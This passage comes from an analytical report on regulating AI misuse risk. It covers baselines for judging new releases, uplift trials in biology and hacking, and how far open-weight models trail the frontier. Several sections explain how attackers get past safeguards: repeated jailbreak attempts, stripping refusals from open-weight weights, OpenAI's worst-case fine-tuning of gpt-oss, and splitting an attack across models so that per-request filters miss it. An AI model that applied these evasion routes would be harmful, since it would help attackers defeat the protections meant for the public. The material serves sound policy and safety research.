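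Anthropic therefore fixed a problem that it had argued was harmless, and the government never said publicly which theory it had applied. The incremental-risk theory may still shape future cases. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first of the scale's four proposed criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it.

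Public tests of rival models would make such comparisons easier to check. In June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute came out later, so any halt was incomplete.

### How small increases add up

If a regulator compares each release only with the models already available, total risk can grow without limit. Suppose the regulator allows each release to add up to 3 points of risk over the previous one, and each new model adds 2. The regulator would approve every release, and ten releases would add 20 points.

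| Release | Added since the previous release | Added since the start | Limit of 3 over the previous release | Limit of 10 over a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | Allowed | Allowed |
| **5** | 2 | 10 | Allowed | Allowed |
| **6** | 2 | 12 | Allowed | Stopped |
| **10** | 2 | 20 | Allowed | Stopped |

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the 2026 edition repeats the warning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that risk could grow exponentially if existing models serve as the baseline. This would happen if each release raised risk by the same percentage. At 20%, ten releases would multiply the original risk by 1.2^10, or about 6.2.

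Small increases are also hard to detect. Suppose the points stand for a novice's chance of completing a test task. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level. That is many times more people than took part in Amazon's weapons-planning study. Testers could honestly report "no significant increase over the previous model" ten times in a row while the novice's chance rose from 10% to 30%. A trial that compared the tenth model directly with the baseline would need only about 60 people in each group.

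Statisticians have a similar problem with repeated checks. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) studies AI systems that analyze data and change with every update. A check that wrongly approves a bad version 5% of the time may be good enough to use once. But after 20 bad versions, the chance that it has approved at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, if the errors are independent. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it still grows with each bad version. The paper instead limits the chance of error over the system's whole lifetime.

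### Fixed baselines and cumulative caps

The simplest solution is to keep the baseline fixed. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives two possible baselines: a world in which the attacker has no AI model, and one in which the attacker has only the models available in 2023. If the limit were 10 points above such a baseline, the regulator in the example would stop the sixth release.

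A fixed baseline can also lead a regulator to block a model for no benefit. Suppose earlier open-weight releases have already added 12 points, and a new model provides the same 12 points and no more. The new model fails the test, but blocking it leaves attackers as well equipped as before. The fixed baseline measures how much danger society faces from AI, while the moving baseline measures how much blocking one more model would help. A regulator needs both figures, because a high total is a reason to spend more on defense and to be stricter about the next real increase, even when blocking the latest model would achieve nothing.

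A regulator could instead cap the total of the increases. As in the statistical case, it could allow 3 points for the first release, 1.5 for the second and half the previous amount each time after that, so the total would never exceed 6. But it would be hard to decide who gets to use the allowance. Early releases would use most of it, and a later developer could face a ban for adding less risk than its rivals had. Companies would therefore have a reason to release models before the allowance ran out. Somebody would also have to track the total across developers in the United States, China and elsewhere.

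Total risk can also fall. Defenders can use new models to repair software, and Tse and colleagues would let a society with stronger defenses accept more capable releases. If each release in the example let defenders remove 1.5 of the 2 points it added, ten releases would add 5 points rather than 20. The defensive benefit should be measured rather than assumed, because defenders may take months to install a repair for a flaw that attackers can exploit in days.

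It also matters whether developers can withdraw the models in the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company can quickly shut off a closed model, so a closed model on sale today is a weak justification for releasing an equally dangerous open-weight model that would outlast it. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

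### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

GovAI lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as companies that consider risk relative to competitors' models in their safety policies. They might weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker protection. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general. If criminals can already use an unprotected model, strict filters on an equally capable one may inconvenience honest users without stopping much crime.

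Under a clause added in April 2025 and quoted by AiNews, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to investigate rigorously first and to stay on the more protective side. Companies revise these policies often, so the details may have changed. The versions listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) include OpenAI's from April, Anthropic's from May and Google DeepMind's from September.

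These clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Suppose one company releases an unprotected model with strong hacking skills, and three others relax their safeguards in response. Attackers now have four models, and one of the three may be better than the original at some task on which nobody compared them. If the first company then restores its safeguards, each of the other three can still justify its weaker ones by pointing to the remaining two. A clause would prevent this if it required companies to restore their safeguards by a set date, unless they could show again that an equally capable unprotected model was available from a developer that hadn't relaxed its own safeguards in response to another's release.

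## Does uplift grow gradually or in jumps?

A jump in uplift would give regulators a natural place to set a threshold, but if uplift rose gradually, many thresholds would be about equally good. A smooth but steep rise could also look like a jump, because there are only a few major releases a year.

Most of the direct evidence comes from biology, where researchers give some people a language model and others only the internet. The uplift they find depends heavily on whether participants answer questions, write plans or work in a laboratory.

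### Answering questions at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest gains in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions, using models for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long coding task with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with model access could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and compare their answers.

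Novices with models had an adjusted accuracy of just over 17%, roughly three and a half times the 5% or so for novices without them. The reported figure of 4.16 times appears to be a ratio of odds, as its 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is. The uplift is large by either measure. Experts using only the internet had scores on four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with models beat them on three of those four.

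Models working alone often outperformed novices who had models to help them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. Many participants evidently asked poor questions or passed over good answers. Uplift could therefore rise sharply if people learn to use models better or somebody builds a better interface, and a threshold based on the model's properties would not reflect the change.

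One long virology task showed no uplift. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody needed a model to find it.

The study also used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions developed by the nonprofit SecureBio about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. AI companies have used the test to help decide how much protection their models need. Novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives scores of 22.1% for virologists answering in their own specialties and 43.8% for the best model in the test's original study. Later models reached 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists, according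 to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Model scores rose quickly, with no obvious break at expert level, where it might seem natural to set a threshold.

### Writing plans

In Anthropic's 2025 trials of bioweapon planning, Claude Opus 4 gave a 2.53-fold uplift and Claude Sonnet 4 a 1.70-fold uplift, though the two models came out on the same day and score less than a point apart on Epoch AI's index of general capability (143.1 and 142.3). The gap could reflect a steep rise in uplift or just differences between participants. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for using extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people. In groups that small, one or two unusually able participants could account for much of the gap.

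Anthropic later ran planning trials with PhD-level biologists. Claude Opus 4.5 improved their results 1.97-fold on a virology task. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, an early Mythos model, biologists with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, a 1.7-fold uplift. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

The ratios 2.53, 1.97 and 1.7 can't be read as a decline, because the participants and tasks changed between trials. The highest possible ratio is also lower when the control group does well. Nobody can score above 100%, so people who score 37% unaided can improve at most 2.7-fold, while a novice who starts at 5% could improve twentyfold.

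Results from the second half of 2026 are mixed. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological attack plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's model Beam or Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial had few participants and one extreme result and could have missed a real effect. Comparing two models also mainly shows which one helps more.

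### Working in a laboratory

Making a virus takes physical laboratory work as well as good plans and correct answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes an eight-week trial that tested whether models help people do this work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. It set five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could retry a task as often as they liked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

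Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. Both groups did much worse than anybody had predicted:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers' assumption when planning the trial** | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| **Forecast by specialists and superforecasters** | 12.0% | 27.0% |
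| **Result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers therefore also pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means models could moderately lower the chance or more than double it, though the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

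Partial progress also suggests a benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the group with models had a higher completion rate. When growing cells, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, 2025) was a pilot too small to be conclusive, but its results also leaned towards a benefit.

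The trial is decent evidence against a jump in uplift when models reach expert level on a test. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If that were enough to make novices competent in a laboratory, the group with models should have done far better. The result is much weaker evidence about models released since then.

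### Why gains on tests shrink in the laboratory

One explanation is that experts write the test questions, including the relevant details and the right technical terms, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it, and recognize a bad answer. Participants also differed greatly in how they used the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. But poor use can't be the full explanation, because participants who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

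Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique should look. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, uplift in the laboratory will grow only slowly as chatbots' text improves, and should lag well behind test scores.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a less reassuring explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND, they compared participants' conversations with the models against laboratory notebooks. They focused on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before doing the physical work.

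The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Lack of hands-on skill explains fewer of these failures than it first appears, because many people had also requested wrong materials and then used those. By the final attempt, only 29 people were using a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was 41%.

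The 41% success rate among people who chose correctly is probably too high for everybody, because those people may also have been better at laboratory work. But it gives a sense of what better advice could do. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, without any improvement in manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. These improvements make a fairly sudden rise more plausible, since one software update can correct the same error for every user at once. The rise remains a prediction, because a model that answers old questions better may not give a person more help over eight weeks of work.

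Tests from 2026 suggest models have become very good at some parts of laboratory work but remain unreliable at others. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully, so automation may eventually replace some of the manual skill that novices lack.

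Deciding what to do next is harder for models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met only about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often revealed that they had the knowledge they needed. People who know enough to supply the hint may therefore gain more from these models than novices do. The test is small, and each model tried each task once.

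OpenAI has built a larger test of 100 routine lab tasks. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, while existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers. A high score on those tests can therefore overstate how much a model helps with real lab work.

### How smooth progress can produce a steep rise

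A weapon takes many steps, and failing at any of them can ruin the attempt. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that with seven steps and a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing them all is below 1%. Olvera concludes that a model which helps with only some steps leaves the overall chance extremely low. The same arithmetic also shows how quickly that could change if models improved every step:

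chance of completing the chain = (chance at each step)^7

| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all seven | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.8% | |
| **60%** | 2.8% | 2 points (3.6-fold) |
| **70%** | 8.2% | 5 points (2.9-fold) |
| **80%** | 21.0% | 13 points (2.5-fold) |
| **90%** | 47.8% | 27 points (2.3-fold) |

Each row adds 10 points to the chance of success at every step, but the last row adds about 13 times as many points to the final chance as the 60% row does. The table shows no jump, but a regulator who saw results only for the 50% and 90% models would think one had occurred.

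The last column also shows why two people could disagree about where the danger grows fastest. The gains in percentage points get bigger towards the bottom of the table, but the biggest gain as a ratio is at the top, where success is still very rare. Percentage points matter more for predicting how many attacks will succeed, because the expected number is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success.

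The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice someone who succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the others. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but the average chance of completing the chain is about 24% instead of 0.8%, because the skilled half usually succeed at each step. The simple formula can therefore badly understate the risk from a mixed group that includes some skilled people.

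It also assumes a single attempt at each step, but a patient attacker can try again. With three independent attempts, a 50% chance of success at each step becomes 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven steps rises to 39%. Each laboratory attempt takes time and materials, and Olvera adds that someone working in secret can't easily call a technician when equipment breaks.

Uplift can also rise suddenly because steps are rarely equally hard. Suppose a novice has a 95% chance at each of six steps and a 5% chance at the seventh. The overall chance is about 4%. If a new model raised only the hard step, to 50%, the overall chance would be about ten times higher, at 37%. But if four of the seven steps depend on manual skill and stay at 50%, even perfect help with the other three can't raise the overall chance above 6.25%. A jump in uplift therefore depends more on whether models can remove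 the last serious bottleneck than on their average quality.

Differences between people tend to make overall uplift more gradual. A biology graduate might overcome the last bottleneck with a model that is still useless to a beginner, who might need a much later one. Even if each person went suddenly from incapable to capable, the number of capable people would rise gradually as models became good enough to help one group after another. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training to benefit more than novices in some cases, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also expect well-resourced groups to gain less in relative terms, although a small improvement in such a group's abilities could matter more.

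### Hacking

In hacking, models can do much of the work themselves, whereas in biology a person still has to do the lab work. A hacking test score should therefore be closer to what an attacker could achieve, even though the test networks are artificial.

Hacking attempts are also easier to repeat than laboratory work. A long attack on a computer network can involve dozens of steps. If a model had a 90% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps, it would complete the attack about 3.4% of the time. At 95% per step it would succeed 19% of the time, and at 99% about 72%, so the success rate rises fastest when the model is already quite reliable. But a program can repeat the attack many times. At 3.4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, provided that the failures don't alert the defenders. A model can therefore be dangerous for hacking while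 it is still too unreliable to be dangerous as a laboratory assistant.

In the UK and US government tests of July 2026, whether progress looked like a jump depended heavily on what testers counted. In the 32-step network attack, the best US models got about 1.7 times as far as Kimi K3. On the browser flaws, testers counted how often a model ran its own code on the target, which Kimi K3 never did and the best US models did about half the time. These results could both come from the same gradual improvement, because an all-or-nothing score stays at zero until a model can do every part of the task.

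A criminal with little skill who works alone with a model needs it to complete the whole task, so the all-or-nothing measure is the better guide to uplift for this group. Partial progress is useful to a professional, who can finish the task.

Anthropic's Mythos models are the most likely example of a jump. In June, both a White House official and the security specialist Alex Stamos described them as ahead of all other models. Anthropic's own test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities suggests a smaller difference, at least for the later versions. Mythos 5.2 scored only about 8 percentage points higher than Opus 5.5. But finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack, so Mythos could still have a large lead in completing attacks.

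The July tests can't show whether the Mythos models broke the trend, because they compare models at one moment. Their results fit a sudden break, but they also fit fast, steady growth on tasks scored all-or-nothing. To identify a break, testers would need scores for a series of models on the same tasks with the same token budget, since a larger budget can make recent progress look faster.

Growth in general capability has sped up at least once. Epoch AI estimates that from April 2024 the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast as before. It also notes a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024 on a test of the length of tasks AI can complete. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. In the year after GPT-4 came out, the best score had risen by less than a point.

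A new training method can evidently speed up progress with little warning. But faster growth doesn't create a natural threshold the way a jump in danger would. Faster progress in 2024 raised scores in general, but the laboratory trial a year later still found no clear uplift for novices.

### A trial across several generations of models

The most useful evidence would come from a trial that gave comparable people the same tasks and varied only the model. The evaluation group METR piloted this design in AI research (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave each person eight working hours to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

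A biology version would need a group with only internet access and at least three generations of models, because results from two models could fit either gradual growth or a jump. The models should run without safeguards, so that a stricter filter on a newer model isn't mistaken for a loss of ability.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) published proposals by a senior author of the laboratory trial, who wants large trials about every six months, or possibly one continuous trial that recruits new participants as models come out. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions. Once a team has recruited participants, adding another model is fairly simple. People who can run such a trial are scarcer than funding. The Active Site trial took four staff more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the participants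 were still in the laboratory.

Repeating the trial at its original size could create the false appearance of a jump. Suppose that 6.6% of people with only the internet complete the core tasks, and that the true figure for people with models climbs steadily from one trial to the next. With 75 people in each group, the approximate chance that each trial finds a statistically significant difference is:

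| True completion rate with models | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 11% |
| **14%** | 32% |
| **20%** | 69% |
| **27%** | 93% |

Even if uplift grew gradually, the early trials would probably show no significant effect and a later one would show a large effect. Newspapers could reasonably describe this as a sudden leap. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing each trial's estimated effect and its uncertainty, and by scoring every step of the task, since partial progress shows up long before many people finish.

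The trials should also include more experienced people. The laboratory trial tested novices, and METR's author expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Expert teams are the most likely to have only one or two bottlenecks left, so a jump could appear among them first and go unnoticed in trials of novices.

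The proposal for twice-yearly trials depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after release. For an open-weight model, a trial would have to finish before the developer published the weights.

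## Does a weaker model without safeguards help attackers more than a stronger one with them?

Uplift trials usually test models with their safeguards switched off, but a criminal with an ordinary account has to get past those safeguards. The criminal may have to choose between a leading model that refuses some requests and a weaker one that refuses none. Regulators are right to concentrate on the most capable models if the leading model is still more useful to the criminal, but a frontier threshold covers the wrong models if the weaker one is more useful.

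The argument that capability matters more than missing safeguards is that a serious attack includes hard steps, and a model that can't do them is no help, even if it never refuses. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the lead of the best closed models more to reliability than to basic knowledge of hacking. They keep a long operation on track, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a finished attack. If so, an attacker with a weaker model may get a lot of correct advice and still fail.

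A weaker model without safeguards could help attackers more than a stronger one with them, because attackers gain nothing when a model refuses and many crimes don't need the best model. For example, people made fake sexual images with image generators that were small enough to run on a phone and far less capable than frontier models.

### Capability multiplied by access

A simple formula covers both arguments:

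help to the attacker = capability × share of it that gets past the safeguards

Capability here means the chance that a model would complete the attacker's task if it cooperated fully, as a model without safeguards always does. In this invented example, the stronger model's capability is 80% on an easy task and 40% on a hard one. The weaker model, which has no safeguards, has a capability of 60% on the easy task and 2% on the hard one.

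| Share of the stronger model's help that gets through | Easy task: stronger model | Easy task: weaker model | Hard task: stronger model | Hard task: weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 80 | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| **75%** | 60 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| **25%** | 20 | 60 | 10 | 2 |
| **5%** | 4 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| **1%** | 0.8 | 60 | 0.4 | 2 |

The two models are equally useful to an attacker when the share of the stronger model's help that gets past its safeguards equals the weaker model's capability divided by the stronger model's. That share is 75% for the easy task and 5% for the hard one, so the weaker model becomes the better choice when safeguards stop more than 25% of the stronger model's help on the easy task, or more than 95% on the hard one.

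UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's capabilities in July 2026. K3 completed an entire 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed model did so in seven of ten.

| What the testers counted | Kimi K3 | Best closed models, safeguards off | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average steps completed in the network attack** | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| **Whole network attack completed** | 1 in 10 | 7 in 10 | 14% |
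| **Attacker's own code run on the target, 41 browser flaws** | 0 | 20 | 0% |

A novice who needs the model to complete the whole network attack would do better with the best closed model even if only a fifth of its help got through. A professional who can use partial progress would do better with K3 unless more than 60% of the closed model's help got through. The 14% figure is very rough, since a model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

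Moonshot's figures for its newer open-weight model suggest that the break-even share has risen. On ExploitBench, the test built on the browser flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 100, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On ExploitGym, a similar test, they scored 20.7 and 42.4. The break-even shares would be about 75% and 49%. These comparisons are loose, partly because Moonshot took some of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards and other companies' documents (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The US models' scores are also labelled "w/ fallback", which probably means that a weaker model answered some of the requests.

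### How much gets past the safeguards

The other half of the formula, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, is harder to estimate. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* used developers' own figures to show that attackers with ten tries at prompt injection, which means writing inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success, so the share depends heavily on whether the company closes the account after the second try or lets the attacker continue.

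Safeguards on biology questions were also weak in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The leading developers have since added stronger filters, but Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 shows that those can fail too. None of these results measures how much of a real attack a current model would help with.

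The share also varies with how the attacker phrases the request. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai on 30 openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten technical tasks that involved writing exploits with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did.

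CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as its developer published it, but an attacker with enough skill can download an open-weight model and remove its remaining refusals. The model then complies with close to 100% of harmful requests, however many the published version refuses.

### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is that an attacker can use several models. Suppose an attack has ten steps. Eight look innocent on their own, such as writing an ordinary program, and two are openly harmful. The stronger model has a 95% chance of completing each innocent-looking step but refuses the harmful ones. The weaker model will attempt every step, with a 70% chance of completing each.

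| Models used | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| **Stronger model alone** | 0 |
| **Weaker model alone** | 0.7^10 = 3% |
| **Both, each where it is more useful** | 0.95^8 × 0.7^2 = 33% |

With both models, the attacker is more than ten times as likely to succeed as with the weaker one alone. Removing either model would prevent most of the successful attacks, so it makes little sense in a case like this one to ask which is more dangerous. The result also means filters that judge each request separately will miss much of the help a leading model gives.

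Price also affects how much a model helps an attacker. At the list prices in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate, but not if the cheaper model is incapable of one of the steps.

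If an attacker privately runs a model without safeguards, no company can suspend their account or give the police a record of their use. An attacker who fears arrest might choose that model even if one with safeguards would help more.

However, running a model costs money even when its weights are free. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, and ITHome points out that a single consumer graphics card can't run them. A lone criminal would have to rent servers or use a hosting company, which might have its own filters.

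Both halves of the formula also depend on the attacker. A skilled group is better at getting past safeguards and needs less help from the model. A beginner needs the model to do nearly everything and is worst at getting past safeguards, so may get little from either kind of model. RAND (2026) draws a similar distinction for biological weapons. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources, but a well-funded group or a state is more likely to be deterred by the cost of an attack or the risk of getting caught.

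### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to consider both capability and access when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could before publishing the weights. The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could improve an existing model but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch.

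The researchers made one version that no longer refused harmful requests. They then trained it further for biology, with a web browser and expert material, and separately for hacking, on 264 practice puzzles. They compared the results with two kinds of model:

- **OpenAI's closed model o3.** For biology they used a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse. For hacking they used the ordinary version, because it refused only 0.7% of the time.
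- **Rival open-weight models.** These were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, with no extra training.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's three other tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though mostly by small margins.

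In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The altered model did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher on every test. No model completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker might accept that many tries when searching software for flaws in private, but not when trying to stay hidden on a target's network.

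A refusal reveals little about what an open-weight model can do once someone alters it. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds because the biology tests used a version of o3 that never refuses, which effectively assumes that an attacker can get past all of its safeguards and receive all of its help. On the tests where the two models scored nearly the same, an attacker who could get only half of o3's help would have been better off with the altered gpt-oss.

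The comparison with rival open-weight models is more useful, because attackers could already use those models freely. But it probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since OpenAI did not give the rivals the same extra training. Wallace and colleagues also admit that most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and that their training data was fairly small, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model.

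Newer models have since overtaken every model in the study. None of the 2025 models could complete OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints, but a year later Kimi K3 completed the government testers' network attack in one of ten attempts. The two tests used different networks, but the study's reassuring hacking results still don't apply to the open-weight models of late 2026.

### How far open-weight models trail

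Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models. If they were years behind, the weaker model in the comparison would fail at most dangerous tasks. UK AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long network attack, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

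The summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models four months behind the frontier overall in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking that October. GLM-5.3 was then the strongest open-weight model at hacking on Epoch's index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

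Epoch AI's trend for the best models, about 14 points a year on its general index, gives a rough conversion from months into capability:

points behind = 14 × months behind ÷ 12

| Estimate | Lag | Points behind at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI**, general capability | 4 months | 4.7 |
| **UK AISI**, short hacking tasks | 4 months | 4.7 |
| **UK AISI**, long network attack | Almost 7 months | About 8 |
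| **Epoch AI**, hacking | 6 to 7 months | 7 to 8.2 |
| ***How far behind are open models?***, public tests | 4 to 6 months | 4.7 to 7 |
| ***How far behind are open models?***, private tests | 8 to 10 months | 9.3 to 11.7 |

The conversion is only a guide for the hacking rows, because the trend describes general capability. It also seems to understate the gap. When Epoch AI measured the general lag directly, four months corresponded to 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while the conversion gives 4.7. Epoch AI's October 2025 figures were three months and 7 points.

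The likely reason is that leading models improve in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January and a rival reaches 158 in April. An open-weight model that scores 150 in April is three months behind the frontier but 8 points below it. Progress may also be faster now than the long-run trend. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was probably about six months behind the closed frontier, a shorter lag than that of earlier open models, but added that "the months are denser now".

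The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate how capable open-weight models are. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, and Mowshowitz expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. UK AISI's results show the same pattern, with a wider gap on long attacks than on short tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong while lacking some of the closed models' ability to generalize. UK AISI is more cautious, since it had fewer long attacks to test and can't tell whether the open models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of the plan.

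These findings support the capability argument for long, complicated operations, but attackers don't always need such operations. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A model half a year behind the frontier can evidently already do something that a criminal would pay for, and the leading models' extra skill adds little for such a task.

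### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the open-weight version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

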